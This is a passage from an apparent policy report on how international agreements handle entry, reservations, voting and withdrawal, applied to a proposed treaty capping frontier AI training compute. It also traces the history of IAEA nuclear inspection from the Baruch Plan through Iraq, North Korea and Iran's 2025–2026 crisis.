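According to a declaration published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 178 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, including 35 of the 44 that must ratify it before it can enter into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Any one of these nine governments can keep the treaty out of force even if the other eight ratify it.

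The treaty has had some effect even though it is not in force. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network that detects explosions, and North Korea is the only state that has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. In The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that if one state resumed testing, others could test in response.

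The Paris Agreement's double threshold for entry into force did not require any particular state to ratify. A group of states needed more than 45 per cent of emissions to block it, and the United States and China together had only about 38 per cent. The agreement entered into force in less than a year. The Kyoto Protocol used similar numbers but counted only industrialised countries' emissions. Once the United States had refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004.

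A threshold for an AI agreement measured in computing power would probably work more like Kyoto's, because so much of the world's capacity is in the United States. That may be unavoidable if an agreement without the leading developers would be useless.

An entry threshold also protects members only at the start. The Paris Agreement remains in force although the United States has left it twice. Some treaties therefore also set a minimum membership for staying in force. A 1931 convention on road signs, for example, was to end if fewer than five parties remained. If one state's defection could ruin an agreement, it would need a similar rule that ended it when any of certain named states left. Otherwise, its members could remain bound after the agreement no longer served its purpose.

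### Knowing what one accepts

States often cannot foresee what a treaty will require of them in ten years. One answer is to divide the commitment into parts, so that a government accepts only what it understands and is willing to do.

A reservation is a statement that a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change part of it for itself. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they defeat the treaty's object and purpose. An optional protocol is an additional agreement that binds only the parties that also join it, so a state can accept the main treaty and decline the protocol.

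Trinidad and Tobago joined an optional protocol that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee about breaches of the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. In 1998 it left the protocol and immediately rejoined with a reservation that excluded complaints from prisoners sentenced to death. The committee found the reservation invalid and treated the country as bound by the whole protocol. In 2000 Trinidad and Tobago left for good.

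Helfer concludes from this dispute that striking out a reservation does limited harm if the treaty allows exit, because a state that would never have joined without the reservation can leave. If the treaty has no exit, striking it out binds the state to a promise it expressly refused to make.

Reservations and optional protocols attract more members, but the members that most need restricting are also the most likely to opt out. For example, an AI agreement could put incident reporting in the main treaty and inspections in an optional protocol. If the states with the largest data centres joined only the treaty, the protocol would not cover most of the sites worth inspecting.

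### Votes, vetoes and opt-outs

States that join an agreement still need some control over how it changes. Consensus gives them the most control because any member can block a proposal, but it also means the group can go no further than its least willing member will accept. In the mid-1990s, UN talks on landmines produced only modest limits because the states that used mines most would not agree to more, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to write a complete ban outside those talks. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban in Ottawa. It was far stronger than anything agreed by consensus, but the United States, China and Russia never joined.

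Majority voting is faster, but it can bind a member to a rule it voted against. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, two thirds of the parties voting can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every party. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. When a state joins, it therefore knows which chemicals the majority may restrict further, but not how far.

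AI makes this kind of boundary harder to draw. A treaty might let a council lower a limit on the computing power used to train a model. As better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing power, the council would have to lower the limit just to keep the restriction equally strict. A government that had accepted a rule for a few giant data centres could find a majority applying it to ordinary companies.

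Weighted voting gives more influence to the members that contribute most or have most at stake. In the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy. The most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block them alone. A similar council for AI might persuade the leading powers to join, but smaller members would be agreeing to follow rules that they could neither pass nor stop.

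An opt-out returns some control to a member that loses a vote, but other governments can still pressure that member not to use it. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a three-quarters majority can change the hunting rules, but a government that objects within 90 days is exempt from the change. When the majority voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, Norway objected, and it still hunts whales legally. Japan also lawfully objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters.

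Members of the World Health Organization have a similar right to reject changes to its health regulations, and the United States used it in July 2025. Opt-outs would be most dangerous in an agreement to stop a race, because the state in the lead has the strongest reason to opt out, and its rivals would then have little reason to hold back.

A state can also gain influence by threatening to leave. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, pressed them to change, and later rejoined. The United States also once gave notice that it would leave a treaty on airline liability, obtained the new rules it wanted, and cancelled the notice before it took effect. This works best for a member whose money or markets the others need, so an equal legal right to leave gives a large state far more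 say than a small one.

### The right to leave

Helfer sorts treaties into six types by their exit rules. Some let a party leave at any time. Some bar exit for the first few years, as the Paris Agreement did for three, while others allow it only at fixed intervals or on a single occasion. A fifth type ends a state's membership automatically when that state ratifies a successor treaty. The sixth has no exit clause, and under the Vienna Convention a party to such a treaty normally has no right to withdraw on its own unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right.

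Most exit clauses require notice but no reasons. Arms control treaties, however, usually let a party leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and they require it to say what those events are. The leaving state judges for itself whether they have happened. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* argues that it must judge in good faith, but these clauses usually provide no court to decide whether it has.

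Governments are more willing to join an agreement, and may promise more, when they can leave if it turns out badly. But an easy exit also weakens those promises, because a state that expects its partners to leave when compliance becomes burdensome has less reason to spend money on complying itself. If leaving is too hard, some states will never join, and others will stay and break the rules. Helfer concludes that the best restriction on leaving depends on the problem, the number of parties and their relative power, and doubts that negotiators can calculate it precisely.

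States occasionally leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Some 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had lost at least one member. These figures are weak evidence of how secure an important treaty is, because a foreign ministry clearing out obsolete agreements counts the same as a state abandoning arms control. They also leave out threats to withdraw.

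Prohibiting exit does not reliably stop states from leaving. The United Nations Charter has no exit clause, but Indonesia left the UN in 1965 and returned the next year. The UN treated its absence as a pause in participation.

Leaving a treaty also differs from cheating on it, because a state that withdraws does so openly and lawfully. The other members have time to respond, and the treaty's penalties do not apply to what the state does afterwards. Germany, Italy and Japan left the League of Nations in the 1930s and so escaped even its mild sanctions. A body can therefore penalise only members that would rather accept the penalty than leave, unless the treaty restricts exit or governments outside it apply their own pressure.

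### Five departures from the landmine ban

A party can withdraw from the landmine treaty by giving six months' notice and a full explanation. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). All five border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine. Poland's exit was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, and no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before.

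Each of the five had kept the ban for years while Russia, a non-party, remained free to use mines. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of the Finnish case by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes the reversal mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. It also finds that political changes in Finland and the United States contributed.

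The other parties expressed "regret" in the final report of their annual meeting, and several complained that the wording was too weak. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) lists the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross, more than 100 Nobel laureates and at least 22 member states among those who voiced deep concern. None of the five reversed its decision. Finland, which destroyed more than a million mines after joining in 2012, now plans to buy a million new ones for about €100 million.

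Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties rejected this, and Norway, Austria and Colombia were among the states that filed formal objections, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The rule against wartime withdrawal is meant to keep the ban in force when armies most want to break it. It also gives a state that fears an attack a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

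Withdrawals also caused problems for some members that stayed. Sweden reads the treaty strictly, so its troops may not plan or operate alongside Finnish mines, although the two countries are allies (Nordic Defence Sector, *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces*, 2026). The treaty has survived so far, with 162 parties, and voluntary restraint lasted longest in countries with no dangerous neighbour outside it. Global Rift notes that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

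Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, sees the same weakness in Finland's AI diplomacy. In October 2026 President Alexander Stubb helped convene leaders from 29 countries to discuss keeping the most advanced models under human control. Other countries develop most of those models, and Stubb had justified Finland's withdrawal from the landmine ban by pointing to a state that never joined it.

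### Ending an agreement to limit frontier AI

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) applies these questions to a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some less capable states have not, and that no member can shut down another's data centres. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke asks what conditions should be met before members raise the cap or end the agreement.

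It judges seven possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom a condition leaves each state, and precedent is how well similar terms have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

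| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and social preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
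| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

(For an agreement with no condition, the paper's text rates precedent low instead of medium.)

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the reasons behind them are useful. A fixed date is easy to check, yet companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A state that wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents. Progress in safety research is the most accurate measure, but experts disagree about how much would be enough.

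Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption, which would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This protects a state from conditions it did not foresee, but a government that expected to win a race could gain by rejecting every proposal and then refusing the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide instead, which would remove that veto but take some control from the other members.

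A member could also leave after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The paper bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But the cap limits training, not construction, so a member could build its own data centre while the cap was in force and then give notice. The other members would have four months to react to a rival that was ready to start training.

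If there were no capable outsider, Finke would include no withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a doubtful model because it allowed withdrawal on two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Members also could not count on general treaty law to release them. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke thinks an outsider nearing the frontier might qualify, but anyone drafting this agreement would have foreseen that.

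## Nuclear inspection by consent, with enforcement left to others

In 1946 the United States proposed an international body that could inspect nuclear plants and make sure violators were punished. The proposal failed, and governments later built a system that separates the two jobs. The IAEA inspects states that have agreed to let it in, while the UN Security Council or individual governments decide what happens to violators. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean some version of this arrangement.

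### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

The UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. At its first meeting, on 14 June, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, license and inspect all others, and control the world's uranium and thorium. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

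Most of this came from a report that a committee under the American official Dean Acheson had overseen that spring. The report contained no penalties. It argued that if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, discovering any other such plant would be a clear warning, and the other powers would have perhaps a year to react. Baruch thought a warning was of little use without a promise of punishment. Acheson thought the promise was empty, because punishing a great power would mean war regardless of the treaty's terms.

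Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. States would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing weapons within three months of the convention taking effect, and within six months they would pass their own laws to punish violations. The first version of the proposal included no international inspectors and kept the veto. It therefore met even the strong form of the non-coercion doctrine, while Baruch's proposal would have violated the weak form if "punishment" included military action.

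On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and by 1948 the commission was deadlocked.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should disarm first, as well as about the veto, which accounts of the dispute often emphasize. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working, and the plan gave no dates. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits, admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb project. Gromyko wanted the American bombs destroyed first and controls worked out later.

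A compromise on the veto would not have settled this second dispute. Each government feared the period in which it had given something up and the other had not. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. A plan without international penalties would probably have failed over the same question, so the failure of the Baruch Plan is weaker evidence against coercive bodies than it appears. Gromyko's proposal left punishment to each state's own laws, and the United States still rejected it because nobody could have checked whether states were complying.

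### The settlement of 1957 and 1968

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest approach, an agency that would help states use nuclear technology peacefully and check that they did not use the help to make weapons. This agency became the IAEA, whose statute came into force in July 1957.

A state can join the agency without accepting inspectors. Under the statute, the agency applies safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material, to projects it assists and where states request them. For its first decade or so, it mostly monitored individual reactors and fuel shipments whose supplier had insisted on inspection.

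The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970, turned these scattered arrangements into a general duty. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to sign a safeguards agreement covering all their nuclear material. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. They also gain some assurance that their neighbours will not acquire nuclear weapons, which probably mattered more to many governments than the technology.

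A state that signs a safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Inspectors compare the state's accounts with what they find, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They visit most often where the material is closest to weapons grade.

| Question | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal | Present system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants? | An international authority | States | States and companies |
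| Who inspects? | The authority | Nobody, in the first version | The IAEA, where a state has accepted safeguards |
| Who punishes violators? | The UN, with no veto | Each state, under its own laws | The Security Council, with a veto, or governments acting alone |
| What happens to existing bombs? | Disposal once controls work | Destruction within three months | Five states keep theirs and promise to negotiate |

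India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The system cannot make them join, but it does discourage states from staying out. Since 1992, the main exporters of nuclear technology have generally refused to supply states without full safeguards, although they exempted India in 2008.

The original safeguards had a serious gap, because in practice inspectors checked only what a state had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that accept this supplementary agreement must report much more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit other locations, usually on 24 hours' notice. The protocol is optional. Most states have accepted it, but Brazil and Argentina, which both enrich uranium, have long declined.

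### What the agency does when it finds a breach

Article XII.C of the statute sets out how a suspected breach becomes a matter for the Security Council:

1. Inspectors report the problem to the agency's director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states.
2. The board decides by majority vote whether the state has failed to comply. No member has a veto.
3. The board calls on the state to put matters right immediately.
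4. The board reports the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, it may lose nuclear assistance and its membership rights.

Under the safeguards agreements, the board can also go to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has diverted no nuclear material. It does not have to prove that a diversion took place, so a state cannot protect itself simply by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

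Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot enter a site against the wishes of the government that controls it. The agency can request a special inspection at a place the state has not declared, but if the state refuses, the agency can only report the refusal and withdraw its assistance. Losing assistance matters little to a state that makes its own fuel and receives hardly any. Stronger measures have to come from the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can block them. In 2011, for example, the agency's board reported Syria for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed four years earlier, and the Council took no action.

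Governments on the board can also delay reporting non-compliance. Article XII.C requires the board to report it but sets no deadline, even after a formal finding. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and put off the report. A year later, in a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it repeated the finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, and said it stood ready to address the report's "timing and content". It also expressed support for a diplomatic solution, and delaying the report can leave room for negotiation.

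### Iraq under inspection it could not refuse

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in buildings it had not declared, some of them at Tuwaitha itself. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel, and hoped to have enough for a bomb before the next inspection.

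Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991 before it could build a nuclear bomb. In April, Security Council Resolution 687 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its weapons-usable nuclear material and accept inspection at any site the inspectors named, and the Council's trade embargo would stay in place until it complied. Iraq formally accepted these terms, but it had little choice.

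The new inspectors found far more than the old ones had. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to return documents about the weapons programme, but the team kept them. By 1994 the agency had removed the last weapons-usable material and destroyed the main facilities, and by 1998 it saw no sign that Iraq could still produce such material in any useful quantity.

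Compulsory inspection therefore worked, but the embargo did great harm to ordinary Iraqis, and the conditions that made inspection possible are unlikely to recur often. Iraq had just lost a war, its opponents controlled much of its airspace, and the permanent members of the Council agreed with one another. That agreement faded during the 1990s. Trust in inspection also suffered from reports that American intelligence had used the UN's other inspection team, which covered chemical, biological and missile programmes, to spy on the Iraqi military. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them.

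Iraq readmitted the inspectors in November 2002 under threat of invasion. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that they had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their investigators eventually concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. A government facing a similar threat later might reasonably doubt that cooperation would protect it.

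### South Africa opens its records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s and had begun a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme dismantled soon after taking office in 1989, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993.

The agency then had to establish that South Africa, which had secretly built bombs, had kept none of the material. The government let inspectors go wherever they asked, interview staff and read years of production records. The records were incomplete and the calculations difficult, but the agency found no sign that South Africa had held anything back.

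South Africa is the best example of disarmament by consent because no international body ordered it to disarm, but it was still under pressure. The Security Council had imposed an arms embargo in 1977, and many governments restricted trade because of apartheid. The security threats that had justified the bombs were also receding, as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, and the white government was preparing to hand over power. The inspectors succeeded because South Africa wanted to be believed. They could not have created that wish, and the case offers little evidence about how inspection would work with a government that still wants its weapons.

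### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Samples from the site pointed to several operations, which could have produced more plutonium. Satellite photographs from the United States showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores, where further samples could have settled the question.

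In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, and China opposed sanctions.

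Inspectors had found the discrepancy, but governments had to decide how to respond. The United States considered bombing the reactor site, then chose to negotiate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium plants in return for regular shipments of fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. For eight years inspectors watched the frozen plants and kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods under seal, although they never got their special inspection.

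The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003.

Article X of the treaty allows a party to withdraw if it gives three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and states the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Many governments disputed this, and the treaty's members have never formally decided whether North Korea is still a party. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

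The payments stopped North Korea from producing new plutonium for eight years, which neither the agency's request nor the Council's appeal had achieved. But North Korea also used its treaty membership to gain time, then left when it suited. A planned response to withdrawal might have helped, but the Council had none. A rule against withdrawal would have made little difference, since North Korea was already breaking the rules it had accepted.

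### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran has been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and between then and 2010 the Council ordered it to stop enriching and imposed sanctions. Iran kept enriching, but these sanctions, together with much harsher American and European ones, gave it a reason to negotiate.

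In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations, and to limit its stockpile of enriched material to 300 kilograms for 15 years. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions.

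The deal contained two devices for dealing with a reluctant state:

- **Access within 24 days.** If Iran and the agency could not agree on access to a suspicious site, a commission of the eight parties could decide by five votes. Iran could therefore lose even with Russia and China on its side.
- **Snapback.** Any of the participating states could complain to the Security Council of significant non-performance. After 30 days, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

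Snapback reversed the usual effect of the veto, so that it could restore sanctions but not block them. This was close to what Baruch had wanted in 1946, except that Iran agreed to snapback in advance and it could not be used against the great powers.

In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) reports that from then on inspectors had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

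Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, a short technical step from the 90 per cent typical of weapons. It is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to have done so. *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (UN News, 2025) reported that by June 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was warning that Iran's failure to cooperate fully was preventing independent verification. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had not complied with its obligations because it had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites.

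### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of sanctions

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of them. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that no state may suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

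On the first day of the attacks, Grossi had reminded the board that, under resolutions of the agency's members, an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter and the agency's statute. The agency had no means of responding to such an attack. The Security Council did, but the United States could veto any measure. The Council therefore could not enforce the rules against two states that had attacked safeguarded plants, just as it cannot enforce an agreement against a great power that breaks it.

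Inspections partly resumed. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume them. In November, Grossi told the board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). They had not returned to the bombed ones, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an agency report finding that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement.

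Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had triggered snapback on 28 August. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. In the Europeans' view, the old sanctions returned on the night of 27 to 28 September.

Iran, Russia and China rejected this. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had no right to use its penalties, and that the resolution containing snapback expired on 18 October. The agency's board in effect sided with the Europeans on 20 November, when it asked Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with the six older Council resolutions. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. According to the Arms Control Association, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the board's resolution had disrupted cooperation.

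Snapback avoided a Security Council veto, but it could not make Russia or China apply the sanctions. Both countries regard the sanctions as void, which makes them much weaker in practice than they are on paper, especially because Iran sells most of its oil to China.

### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and inspections stopped once more. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026).

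The memorandum offered a possible way back to inspection. American officials read it aloud, and Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) prints the transcript, in which both sides undertook not to attack or threaten each other. i24NEWS's *Full text of US-Iran MoU read aloud by senior administration official* (2026) summarises a provision for diluting the highly enriched uranium inside Iran under the agency's supervision. The two sides were supposed to settle the details in a final agreement within 60 days.

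They disagreed almost at once about what should come first. Grossi said the agency would now carry out inspections. According to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026), a senior Iranian diplomat replied that Iran would settle access to the bombed sites only within a final agreement, and in response to practical American action to end all sanctions. As in 1946, each side wanted the other to concede first. The 17 August deadline passed without a deal.

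Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. According to the agency's June report, inspectors had entered only the site of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel, since the February attacks. The agency also said that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the declared material at the facilities hit in 2025. Its chain of observations had broken, so it could no longer say where the material was or whether anyone had moved it. If inspectors return, they will have to reconstruct what happened in the gap.

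The most worrying material is the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that the agency estimated Iran held on 13 June 2025. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that this was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, and that the agency and Western governments believed most of it had survived the bombing. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by December 2026 nobody had checked it for almost eighteen months.

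Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the Israeli strikes began, but cancelled. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

The same report gave Iran's reasons for refusing. Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear sites, but that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep its data confidential. This fear is reasonable after what happened in Iraq, because an attacker could use a list of uranium storage sites to choose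 targets. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections.

### Did force destroy consent, or had consent already failed?

Iran says the American and Israeli attacks ended inspections, a position its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, set out in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025). Iran's nuclear chief has since ruled out inspections of facilities under threat or attack as long as the agency refuses to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

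The agency's figures support part of this. It had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors were in the country until the bombing began, and the agency itself stopped their work to keep them safe. Whatever Iran was hiding elsewhere, the agency was monitoring its most dangerous declared material on 12 June 2025 and has not done so since.

Those who think consent had already failed can point out that in 2021, four years before any of these strikes, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and giving early notice of new plants. That year the agency also became unable to monitor centrifuge production. Under the early-notice rule, the agency would have known about the Isfahan plant as soon as Iran decided to build it. Iran had also failed for years to explain traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites.

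Iran seems to have refused inspections since then at least partly to gain leverage in negotiations, because danger does not fully explain the refusals. The agency lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left untouched, but in the months before its June 2026 report, Iran gave access to only three of them, which together make up the Bushehr plant. Iran had reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors still worked there from 1 to 3 June, so Iran can evidently arrange an inspection when it wants one.

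The two accounts are compatible because they concern different kinds of inspection. Iran had agreed to let inspectors count what it declared, and that arrangement still worked, imperfectly, until the strikes. In 2021, Iran withdrew its consent for inspectors to look for what it had not declared. That earlier refusal also followed pressure, since Iran had kept to the 2015 limits for a year after the United States left the deal and restored sanctions.

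Inspection did not stop Iran from accumulating uranium, as defenders of the strikes can point out, but it was never meant to. The agency reported the growing stock every few months, and the governments responsible for responding could not agree on what to do. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which inspection could not have done. But it also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium and perhaps of any centrifuges stored elsewhere. Only inspectors on the ground could establish the facts needed to judge whether Iran is now further from a bomb, so the strikes are hard to defend as a substitute for inspection.

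Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 20 September 2026 a member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, submitted an urgent bill to withdraw, arguing that after two attacks membership brought only harm, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). The same article quoted a member of the parliamentary national security committee, who said that Iran would stay in, on instructions from above, and that it should leave only if it had a nuclear weapon. The committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said in November that parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

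If Iran gave notice under Article X, its treaty membership and its safeguards agreement would both end three months later. The older Security Council resolutions would still require it to stop enriching uranium and admit inspectors, but only if snapback restored them, which Iran, Russia and China deny. The Council could pass a new resolution to settle the point, but Russia or China could veto it.

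## Publicity, trade bans and blacklists in other regimes

Nuclear inspectors can refer a violator to the Security Council. Most other regimes instead put pressure on states through publicity, lost privileges or lost trade. This pressure is weakest under the ban on biological weapons and strongest under a banking blacklist run by a body not established by treaty.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

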